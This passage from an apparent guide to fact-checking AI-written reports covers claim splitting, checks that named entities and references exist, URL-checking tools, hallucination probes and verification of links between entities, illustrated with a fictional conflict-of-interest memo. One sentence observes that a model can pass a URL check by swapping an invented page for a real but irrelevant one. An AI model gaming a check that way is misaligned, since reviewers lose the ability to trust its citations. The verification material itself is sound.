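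On single claims from Wikipedia, a strong checker called MiniCheck scored 80.0% without splitting and between 71.1% and 76.8% with it, depending on which of three splitting methods was used. AlignScore, a weaker checker, scored 54.8% without splitting. Two of the methods raised its score by up to two points, and the third lowered it by about as much. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the stronger checker, had already found that splitting gave no consistent benefit and took two to four times as much computation.

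Hu and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off. If *A* is the checker's accuracy on a text of a given size, then

accuracy without splitting = *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(part) × (1 − *E*),

where *e* is the chance that a single search misleads the checker and *E* combines the errors from splitting and from several searches. Suppose that a checker is right on 80% of whole claims and 90% of parts, and that *e* is 5%. Without splitting it reaches 76%. With splitting it reaches 81% if *E* is 10%, but only 72% if *E* is 20%. A strong checker gains little from smaller claims and so has little to set against the added errors. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*, so the equations are an explanation that fits their results and not a tested law.

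They did find errors that would raise *E*. Splitting left out context or a causal connection, produced vague references such as "this event", broke simple facts into repetitive fragments, and sometimes changed the meaning. Accuracy rose when they had the model review and correct its own split. The largest gain was on a set of ChatGPT answers, where one method's accuracy went from 57.9% to 67.0%.

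They also argue that splitting helps with longer texts, but their evidence is weak. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the preceding sentences and kept the original labels, although the sources might not support the added sentences. Without splitting, MiniCheck's accuracy fell to 55.5%, close to guessing, and splitting raised it by at most one percentage point.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found that whether splitting a claim helps depends on which evidence accompanies each part. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and human annotators chose the evidence for each part and gave a verdict on the part. A model then judged the whole rumours. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 without splitting and 0.63 when each part came with its own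 evidence and the human verdict. Repeating all the evidence after every part raised the score to only 0.59. On another collection, which had no human verdicts, repeating the evidence lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

This supports giving every claim its own pointers, as the ledger does, but the gain to 0.63 depended heavily on the human verdicts. Without them, the model scored 0.55 even with matched evidence, slightly below its score on unsplit rumours. It reached 0.60 using verdicts it had predicted itself, but that score varied between runs by about as much as the gain. Akhter and colleagues also found that a wrong verdict on a part did more harm than an "unverified" one, so a checker should be able to abstain.

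It is still unclear whether splitting claims helps, even with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave two models from 2026 short claims with the evidence already attached. On one model, direct checking scored 86.2 and their splitting method 85.9. On the other, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. They read 50 of the errors behind the larger gap and traced most to faulty or ambiguous labels in the test and to overly strict verdicts from their method. For claims about numbers, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) reports relative gains from splitting of up to 20% where the evidence conflicts. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made results worse because some sub-questions led the model to side issues.

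All of these experiments score one verdict on a whole claim or text. Someone correcting a report also needs to know which part is wrong, which even an accurate single verdict doesn't show. Splitting is worthwhile for reports even where it makes the verdicts somewhat less accurate, provided that it stops early and each claim has its own evidence. As a compromise, *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) splits a claim such as "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" into parts and uses them to search for evidence, but gives one verdict on the whole claim.

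### Claims that a report never writes down

A report can depend on an unstated claim, most commonly that two mentions of a name refer to the same person.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a short AI-written biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but they belong to two different men, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. A checker that checks each claim separately accepts them all, although the person in the biography never existed.

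Chiang and Lee measured how often this happens by collecting 500 names that several people share and asking language models for biographies based on retrieved Wikipedia passages. Human raters first counted a fact as supported if any page on a person of that name supported it. They then grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checked each group against a single person's page. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of supported facts fell from 94.8% to 78.4%. For ChatGPT, which was better at keeping namesakes apart, it fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. These models date from 2023 and the rates will have changed since, but checking claims one at a time can still miss a biography that combines facts about different people, whichever model wrote it.

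Wikipedia has a separate page for each person, which makes the grouping fairly easy to check. A case file usually mixes everyone together, and language models do not reliably sort out who is who. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, two Claude models judged 372 borderline pairs of author names and agreed on only 157. Both models also merged two researchers named Kim with different given names, apparently because the two shared co-authors.

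A system can at least avoid silently merging people who share a name. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles experts' public work, first checks whether a name could belong to several notable people. If so, it asks the user to choose, or stops if it is running without a user.

Reports leave other things unstated, such as a cause or the assumption that two events happened at the same time. A checker can ask a model to find them. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) instructs a model to list the central premises of a fact-checking article, including those that the journalist only implied, and to cite the passage behind each. A person can also suppose that every written claim is true and ask how the conclusion could still be false. Each answer points to a claim that the report needs but does not state.

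### The Norwell memo as eight claims

Split in this way, the memo's four sentences contain seven claims and depend on an eighth:

| Number | Claim | Place in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Calder Holdings holds a controlling share of Norwell Freight. | Sentence 1 |
| C2 | Reyes controls Calder. | Sentence 1 |
| C3 | Reyes works in city procurement. | Sentence 2 |
| C4 | She approved three Norwell contracts in 2023. | Sentence 2 |
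| C5 | The Reyes of C2 and the Reyes of C3 are one person. | Unstated |
| C6 | Norwell paid Calder. | Sentence 3 |
| C7 | The payment went through Orrin Consulting. | Sentence 3 |
| C8 | There is a conflict of interest. | Sentence 4 |

In the earlier ledger row, the whole second sentence was a single claim, C2. These numbers replace it and will stay fixed now that the splitting is finished. C4 keeps its count and year as qualifiers, so a checker can reject "three" without rejecting the claim that the approvals happened. C6 and C7 are separate because Norwell could have paid Calder by another route.

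An extractor that keeps only written statements would miss C5. In the second sentence, a method like Claimify's would replace "Reyes" with "Dana Reyes", because the previous sentence names her and any group of readers would agree that the memo means her. That reading of the memo is correct, but the procedure does not check whether the records describe one person or two. C2 would go to a checker with R22, the record of Calder's director, and C3 would go with R37, the record of the procurement officer, so nobody would compare the two records.

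C8 could also be dropped, because the selection step might treat "This is a conflict of interest" as an opinion. It has to stay in the ledger, with pointers to C1 to C5, because it is the reason for writing the memo. Working backwards from C8 also turns up C5, the claim that the company director and the procurement officer are the same person. If they are two different people, the memo has shown no conflict, even if C1 to C4 all hold. C8 also depends on Reyes having controlled Calder when the contracts were signed, which a fuller list would include.

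No sentence states C5 directly, so its ledger row gives its place as the step from sentence 1 to sentence 2. Its basis is inference and its pointers are R22.1 and R37.1, so whoever fills in the verdict must read the two records together.

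## Checking that the named people, organisations and sources exist

Once a report has been split into claims in a ledger, the easiest check is whether the people, organisations and documents in those claims exist. It takes little judgement, and a failure is often enough to reject a claim without reading any records closely. If there is no Orrin Consulting, for example, Norwell Freight cannot have paid anyone through it. The check applies to every entity in the report, including the sources in its footnotes.

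### Looking up a name

The search for a name starts with the supplied records, because the report is supposed to be based on them. It should cover the different forms in which the name might appear, such as initials, former names, abbreviations and common misspellings. Search software cannot read some scans, so a person has to look through those.

The next place to look is an authoritative register, a list kept by a body that tries to record every item of a certain kind, such as a national company register, a medical board's list of doctors or a football association's fixture list. The open web comes last because it is the least reliable source, despite having the widest coverage. A page may have copied the name from an AI-written text, so it helps mainly when it leads to a document that is independent of the report.

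Asking the AI system again does not count as a search. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a document in 2023 that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the opposing side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

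Each search ends in one of three results. "Found" means a record or register contains the name. "Not found where it should be" means a source that would list the entity if it existed does not list it. "Not decidable" means no such source exists or the checker cannot access it. Only the second result counts against the claim. The ledger should also note where the checker looked, which spellings they tried and the date, because a register that lacks a company today may list it next month.

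### What a missing entry proves

How much a missing entry proves depends on how complete the register is. Let *c* be the share of real entities of a given kind that the register lists. A real entity is then missing with probability 1 − *c*, while an invented one is almost always missing. A missing entry therefore multiplies the odds that the entity is invented by about

1 ÷ (1 − *c*).

Suppose that 5% of the names in a report are invented, so the odds that any one name is invented are 1 to 19. If a name is missing from a register that lists 99% of real entities, its absence multiplies those odds by 100, and the probability that it is invented rises from 5% to 84%. If it is missing from a directory that lists only 20% of real entities, its absence multiplies the odds by 1.25, and the probability rises to about 6%.

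Published court decisions and journal articles are close to the first case. Their citations usually give a volume and a page in a series that anyone can open, so a checker can look exactly where the item should be. If another article is on those pages, the reference is wrong, even if the index is incomplete. A filing in the Utah case *Garner v. Kadince* cited a decision called *Royer v. Nelson*. Charlotin notes that no official database contained it, and for a court decision that is strong evidence of invention.

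Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers free tools for checking legal citations. One compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it cannot find (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The simpler web form looks up only the first citation in a pasted passage, even if the user pastes in a whole brief. A single system holds the filings of the US federal courts, but most American cases begin in state courts, whose filings the project is still adding. Failing to find a state trial court filing is therefore weaker evidence that it was invented than failing to find a federal opinion.

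No public register lists every private person, and many leave little trace online. A caterer whom a report names as a witness may be real but appear in no source that the checker can open, in which case the result is "not decidable".

The context sometimes supplies a complete list to check against, even for private people. In October 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case after his court had issued an order containing details invented by AI. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed sworn declarations to fictitious people. A checker can find the fictitious people without a population register, because the court's file must contain every declaration the judge relied on.

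### Orrin Consulting

None of the 120 Norwell records contains the name Orrin Consulting. A careful checker would also search for "Orin" and "Orrin" alone, and open any scan the software could not read. Suppose this also turns up nothing.

The AI system wrote the memo from those records, so the name should appear in them. The result for claim C7, that the payment went through Orrin, is therefore "not found where it should be". The absence is more telling because R51 is the record of Norwell's payment to Calder, and a record of a payment through an intermediary would normally name the intermediary.

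A company register could show that a company called Orrin Consulting exists, but not that it has any connection with Norwell. Many consultancies combine a surname with the word "Consulting", so a register may well list one by that name, and the memo's claim would still have no record to support it. If the register lists no such company, Orrin is more likely to be invented, but it could still be registered abroad or be one person's trading name. In either case, C7 should come out of the memo unless somebody produces a document that names Orrin.

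The other names in the memo all appear in the records, so they pass this check. The memo could still be wrong about how they are connected, and "Reyes" could refer to more than one person.

### Checking a reference

To verify a reference, a checker first looks up its identifier to see whether it leads anywhere. This may be a web address, a court citation or a DOI, the permanent number that publishers register for an article. The checker then compares the title, authors and year in the reference with those of the item found. If the report quotes the source, the checker also confirms that the quoted words appear in it.

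A reference can be invented even if its identifier works, so the check must also confirm that the identifier belongs to the paper named. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2023 test in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. All five titles were invented, but the numbers beside them, from the medical index PubMed, belonged to real papers on other subjects.

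The same review covers an analysis of 100 fabricated references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, 27 had some wrong details, and four were cases of "identifier hijacking", in which a false reference carries the identifier of a real work. Hijacked identifiers can be caught by comparing the title in the reference with the title of the work the identifier leads to. Checking web addresses cannot catch them, because the identifiers resolve, though Rao and colleagues claim that this check catches every type in the analysis.

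A broken identifier also doesn't prove that the source is invented. In one study that the review cites, 45% of the real references that AI systems gave on mental health topics contained errors such as invalid DOIs. In another, on medical reviews, only 16% to 20% of the real references had an accurate DOI. If the identifier doesn't lead to the source, the checker should search for the title and authors before recording "not found where it should be".

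For the third check, searching for a distinctive run of five or six words works better than searching for the whole quotation, because line breaks, hyphens and different quotation marks can prevent a match. If the quotation is a translation, the search has to use the wording in the original language.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 AI errors, which gives a rough idea of what each check would catch in court filings. Nonexistent cases made up 53% of the errors, and the first two checks should catch these. False quotations made up 20%, which the third check should catch. The remaining quarter or so were real cases that the filing described wrongly, and finding those errors requires reading the cases.

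A search hit can also be misleading, because judges name invented cases in the rulings that expose them. A full-text search for one of the invented cases in *Mata* finds the judgment against the lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent such cases. A checker has to open the result and confirm that it is the cited decision, not a ruling that mentions the citation.

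Programs can do the first two checks by querying several scholarly indexes in turn, but their published accuracy may be higher than their accuracy in practice. Rao and colleagues report that one such system, CiteAudit, was 97% accurate on generated test sets but only 90% accurate on real-world cases.

### Fabricated references in official work

Organisations with plenty of staff and a strong interest in accuracy have missed fabricated references. One report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had 26 fabricated references among its 492 footnotes. At least 6 of the 67 sources in South Africa's draft policy on artificial intelligence did not exist. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

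These proportions are low, so a spot check can easily miss the fabricated references. A random sample of ten ENISA footnotes would have contained no fabricated ones about 58% of the time. Looking up every reference is safer, and the first two checks take little time for each.

Court filings offer the largest collection of cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total in Charlotin's database at 2,334 on 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in a copy of his page from May. Charlotin includes cases in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on AI-invented material, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

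Nobody knows how many filings used AI or how much invented material went unnoticed, so the total does not give an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. His quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

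The latest quarters are probably less complete than the first, so some of the decline may disappear as he adds older decisions. The legal data company Vaquill reported a total of 2,184 on 10 October, so the total grew by 150 in the next six weeks. At most 117 of those cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 are from earlier periods if he assigns cases to quarters by the date of the decision.

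Tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinate. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and others found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Checking web addresses with a program

AI systems that search the web often cite web addresses in their reports, sometimes more than a hundred in one report. Rao and colleagues published a program called urlhealth that tests these addresses automatically. It first requests only the page's status, without its content. If the site does not accept that kind of request, it requests the full page.

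The site replies with a standard code. Code 200 means that it delivered the page, and 404 means that it has no page at that address. For a 404, the program then asks the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, whether it ever saved a copy. This leads to four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the program found | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Code 200 | Something exists at the address |
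| Dead | Code 404, with an archived copy | A real page has disappeared |
| Likely hallucinated | Code 404, with no archived copy | The page may never have existed |
| Unknown | Any other code, or no connection | A person has to look |

The checker may be able to read an archived copy of a dead page. A live page still needs the second and third checks, because some sites return code 200 with a message that the page is missing, and others redirect every bad address to their home page.

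The unknown group is large because many publishers block programs or demand payment, and some sites limit how often a program can request pages. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses in a real browser and found that 89% led to working sites, though often behind a barrier. However, almost half of the addresses the program had failed to connect to at all were dead.

That last group is important for finding invented organisations. If an AI system makes up a company and its website, there is no site to return a 404, so the connection fails and urlhealth classifies the address as "unknown", although the domain may never have existed. A checker should therefore look up the domain's registration before setting such an address aside.

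### How many cited addresses never existed

Rao and colleagues used a similar method to measure how often AI systems cite invented web addresses. They tested each address in answers that ten systems had already given to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not work and the archive had no copy. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were hallucinated by this definition, depending on the system. In total, 5.4% to 18.5% did not work, including those of pages that had once existed.

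The paper gives 53,090 addresses for this test, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number presumably includes systems that the researchers left out. They excluded 13 systems, three of them because every address those systems cited counted as hallucinated and the systems did not seem to have searched the web. The range of 3% to 13% therefore describes systems that passed a basic test of plausibility.

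Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. Their combined hallucination rate was 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight language models that ran a simpler search. But the combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the simpler systems' average, so the figures do not show that deep research itself leads to more invention.

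Google's agent also cited more addresses than OpenAI's, which makes the difference more noticeable to a reader. It cited 113 per question on average, so at its rate of invention each report would contain about 15 invented addresses. OpenAI's agent cited 41 on average, so each of its reports would contain one or two.

Whether a broken web address once worked can suggest how a system produced it. For OpenAI's agent, 65% of the failed addresses had an archived copy, as one would expect from a system that used a slightly outdated search index. None of the failed addresses from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, so all of them were counted as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without taking them from search results, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the systems.

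A second test covered 168,021 web addresses that three newer models cited in answers to experts' questions from 32 fields. The paper reports only whether these addresses worked. On average, 8.2% did not, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the fewest addresses per question and had the lowest failure rate, so a long list of sources is not evidence that the sources are reliable.

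Rao and colleagues then gave the three models access to urlhealth and asked them to correct their own citations on 435 of these questions. The share of addresses that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

The claim that all three ended below 1% does not quite match the paper's table, which lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated. The table counts every address a model proposed, which may explain the difference. The claim also excludes the unknown group, which made up 10% to 20% of the addresses. If about a ninth of those were dead, as in the browser test, another 1% to 2% of all addresses would not work.

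The improvement is still large, but it depends on how well the model uses the tool. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept producing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work. The test also passes any live address, so a model can satisfy it by replacing an invented page with a real one that only looks relevant, which is another form of post-rationalised citation.

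These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The rates show that a system with web search can invent addresses, but they don't measure how often current systems do so.

### The limits of the archive

The Wayback Machine has saved only part of the web, so a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it looks the same as an invented one. Pages that a site creates on request, such as search results from a company register, are especially likely to be missing, and analytic reports often cite them.

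Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds because they left out addresses with unclear status, some of which were dead. They therefore undercounted addresses that do not work. But they acknowledge in a footnote that missing archive copies inflate their count of invented addresses, since real pages that the archive missed are counted as hallucinated. Without knowing how many such pages there were, the true rate could be higher or lower than the one they report.

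In the earlier formula, the archive is a register whose *c* is unknown and varies from site to site. If the archive has no copy of a cited article, that is fairly strong evidence of invention for a major newspaper but weak evidence for a parish newsletter. It helps to check whether the archive holds other pages from the same site and period. If it has hundreds of them, the absence of the cited page is stronger evidence.

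### Signals inside the model

All the checks so far compare the text with something outside the model. Another approach is to look for signs of invention in the model's calculations. This could mark doubtful names while the model is still writing.

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers, called features, that indicate whether the model recognises an entity. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which these features also helped determine whether the model answered a question or declined to. An "unknown" feature shows that the model doesn't recognise a name, but the name may still be real, because most private people are unknown to any model.

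Obeso and colleagues trained a small program, a probe, to read hidden states and estimate whether a token belongs to an invented entity. For token *i*, the probe computes

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here **h**ᵢ is the token's hidden state near the end of the model, **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in **h**ᵢ, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b*. The function σ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training sets the weights and the constant. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

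A stronger version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers, so that the hidden states separate invented entities from real ones more clearly. Unlike the plain probe, these adapters can change what the model writes.

Obeso and colleagues compared both versions with semantic entropy, an older method that asks the model the same thing several times and measures how much the meanings of its answers vary. They scored each method by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen invented entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the results were:

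| Method | AUC | Recall at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Plain probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

A probe with an AUC of 0.90 can still flag more real names than invented ones. If 50 of 1,000 names in a report are invented, a probe with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate flags 35 of them along with 95 real names. Only about 27% of the flagged names are invented, and the probe misses the other 15 invented names. Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes reliable enough for high-stakes use. When they used the scores to stop a model from answering doubtful questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

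The labels used to train the probes and to score them contain errors too. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. A human agreed with its labels on 84% of 50 examples. In a separate test, the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

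The training also treated "insufficient information" as a sign of invention. This merges two results a checker should keep separate, "not found where it should be" and "not decidable". A probe trained this way may flag obscure real people because the web has little about them.

Reading hidden states requires access to the model, which most commercial providers do not give. But you can use a probe on one model to check text from another by running the text through the first model. In tests on five open models, this typically lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04. However, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model has not learned everything a larger one has. This is a drawback when using a small open model to check a report from a leading system.

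In a December 2025 follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang replaced the plain formula with a small neural network. They report that this raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recall at a 10% false alarm rate matters more to someone working through flags, and it rose only from 69% to 70%. The results need confirmation because the table gives identical values for AUC and accuracy, two different measures that would rarely agree to four decimal places.

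A more basic limitation for reports based on a case file is that probes are trained to check names against general knowledge, not against the file. They are also not built to detect a false link between two real entities. In the Norwell memo, a probe might well flag Orrin Consulting. It could just as easily flag Norwell Freight and Calder Holdings, which are in the records but would not be in any model's training data.

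## Checking the links between real people and organisations

A report can name only real people and organisations and still claim links between them that no record shows. Obeso and colleagues consider this the core limitation of their probes, which detect invented entities, because many factual errors are false relationships between real ones. When their labelling system could not attribute an error to one name, it sometimes marked a whole phrase. This caught some errors it would otherwise have missed, but made it less clear what counted as an entity.

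### Why models state false links

Models seem more likely to guess about some relationships than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a possible reason in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. A model represents names as lists of numbers called hidden states. For some relationships, a single formula turns the numbers for any subject into roughly the numbers for the right answer. Lu and colleagues suspected that a model can apply such a formula to a subject it knows nothing about and get a plausible answer. Where no formula fits, the model has to recall the particular fact, and it may be more likely to decline to answer if it can't.

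The formula is

**ô** = *W***s** + **b**,

where **s** is the hidden state for the subject and **ô** is the prediction for the answer. The researchers fitted *W* and **b** to three quarters of the known pairs for each relationship. On the remaining quarter, they measured how much closer the prediction came to the real answer, **o**, than the subject itself was:

linearity = average of [cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)].

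The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the paper's examples, linearity is 0.94 for the country a landmark is in and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

They then asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects, such as who runs "Dalete Systems", with 200 questions for each of 15 relationships. The models should have declined to answer, so any specific answer counted as a hallucination. The more linear the relationship, the more often the models made up an answer. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. The pattern also held in three other models, including one with 123 billion parameters.

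A second test, closer to the problem of false links, used real subjects. The more linear a relationship was, the more likely a model's wrong answers were to name something real and of the right kind (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). One model answered Nike when asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. For a less linear relationship, a model named "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, but no publicly known person has that name. Looking up the names would expose the invented father but not the false link to Nike, so checking names helps least with the most linear relationships.

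Lu and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not show a cause. Some relationships also have few possible answers, such as countries or constellations, so guessing is easy whatever happens inside the model. Their controls suggest that linearity matters even after accounting for this, but they could not fully separate the two factors. When the models did answer questions about real subjects, they were right more often on the more linear relationships, so linear relationships are not generally unreliable.

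A simpler cause of false links is that two names appear in the same text. In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, pairs of terms from scientific sentences and asked it to name the relationship between them or answer that there was none. The model asserted a relationship for 1,430 of the 1,475 pairs that had none (96.9%). Across the full test, only 16% of the relationships it asserted were correct.

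Their remedy first cuts each sentence down to the words that connect the two terms grammatically. A model with extra training then judges each pair of terms and reviews all its answers for the sentence together. This reduced the average rate of false relationships to 7.9% across eight test sets. The 96.9% figure came from only one of those sets, so the difference between the two figures doesn't reliably show how large the improvement was.

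Other evidence is much more favourable to the models. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 links that a research system had extracted from its sources and found fault with 2.4%. In 1.48% the source was related but did not directly state the link, 0.65% had no basis in the source, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning. The different tasks probably explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues made the model judge every pair they gave it, whereas the research system chose which links to record. Anyone who asks a model "How are Norwell and Calder connected?" is also giving it a pair to judge. It is safer to ask whether a record states any connection and to request the passage.

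Models also infer relationships from how names sound. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The supplied data listed MarketMakers as both a business conference and a PLS event. The model chose another PLS event, Dealmakers Expo, with the explanation that it "sounds like a business-focused event". On average, 29.65% of the answers from three LLM-based knowledge graph reasoning systems contained a hallucination, although the systems had retrieved relevant facts.

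Restricting a model to real names removes invented entities, but the model can still guess false links between real ones. In *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a model could answer only with entities from the supplied data or with "unknown". Between 46% and 63% of its answers still named a wrong entity, depending on the test set. In some cases the right answer may have been missing from the data, in which case the model should have answered "unknown".

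### Four questions about each link

Researchers usually write a link as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Calder Holdings, owns, Norwell Freight). *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines a knowledge graph as a collection of such triples. When the graph is drawn, the subjects and objects are points and the relations are arrows between them.

The checker first compares the type of relation in the triple with the type in the record. A report can easily overstate a relation, for example by describing a supplier as a partner or a director as an owner. A director helps run a company but may own none of it, and may be one of several directors.

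The direction of a link matters too, because "Calder owns Norwell" and "Norwell owns Calder" contain the same words. The West Midlands document contains this kind of error in its account of the Amsterdam canal incident. One of the faulty links in *A Tale of Two Graphs* also reversed cause and effect. In that link, media misrepresentation worsened legal barriers for transgender people, but in the source, the legal barriers worsened the misrepresentation.

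A plain triple has no place for a date, so a link's dates need a separate check. Sansford and colleagues leave out attached properties such as dates, so their graph cannot distinguish a director who left in 2019 from one who served in 2023. A ledger can record the period of each link as a qualifier. If a conclusion combines two links, the checker also has to confirm that their periods overlap.

Finally, someone has to check whether the link is in the record or the system inferred it. Two companies may share an address because one owns the other, or because they both use the same accountant. If the record shows only the shared address, ownership is an inference. An inferred link may be right and useful, but the ledger should mark it as inferred.

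### One person or two

All four questions assume that the name in the report and the name in the record refer to the same entity. Entity resolution tests that assumption, but it can mistakenly treat two people as one (a false merger) or one person as two (a false split).

A false merger is particularly harmful in a report about connections. If one person has five contacts and a namesake has eight, merging them makes each of the five appear indirectly connected to each of the eight, creating up to 40 false connections. A false split hides real connections. If a company director and a city official are the same person but appear under different spellings, a conflict of interest can go unnoticed.

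Software looks for matches by comparing spellings, allowing for small variations, or by comparing the meanings of descriptions. *Entity resolution and deduplication*, documentation from the graph database company Neo4j, calls each of these "a signal, not an identity proof". Checking the type of entity can separate Apple the company from the fruit, but it cannot separate two people with the same name.

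Other identifiers are needed for that. Neo4j's guide *What Is Entity Resolution?* gives examples from healthcare, including dates of birth, address histories and insurance or patient numbers. How much an identifier proves depends on whether it agrees or differs:

| Identifier | If two records agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Weak evidence of one person | Weak evidence of two, because people use initials and change names |
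| Full date of birth | Strong evidence when the name also matches | Two people, unless a record contains an error |
| Address or employer | Useful if the periods overlap, though relatives and colleagues share them | Little evidence, because people move |
| Number from the same official register | Normally settles the matter | Normally two entities, unless the register issued a second number |

A matching birth year is weaker evidence of identity than a matching full date of birth. If births are spread evenly over 50 years, two unrelated namesakes have about a 1 in 50 chance of sharing a birth year, but only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of sharing a full date. If the surname is common, the year alone could easily match by chance.

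If the records contain no useful identifiers, the two entries should stay separate, with a note that they may be the same person. A merger is hard to undo unless each fact is still linked to the record it came from.

### Comparing the report's links with the source

Programs can check many links at once. In GraphEval, a language model turns the text under review into triples. A second model, trained to predict whether one text follows from another, then compares each triple with the source text. If the second model gives any triple a more than 50% probability of being inconsistent with the source, GraphEval flags the whole text and can show which triples caused the flag.

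*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) lists results for SummEval, a collection of news summaries, on which GraphEval raised the balanced accuracy of three judging models by 4 to 11 percentage points, to between 71.5% and 79.2%. GraphEval converts only the summary into a graph and leaves the source as text, so an extraction program can't lose any of the source.

HalluGraph, designed for legal documents, extracts graphs from both sides and measures how much they overlap. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, use three scores between 0 and 1:

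entity grounding (EG) = answer entities with a match ÷ all answer entities

relation preservation (RP) = answer links with a match ÷ all answer links

composite fidelity index (CFI) = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP.

Two entities match if they have the same type and the same text, ignoring minor differences in form. Two links match if both ends match and the relations are compatible. The weight α is typically about 0.7, so names count for more than links.

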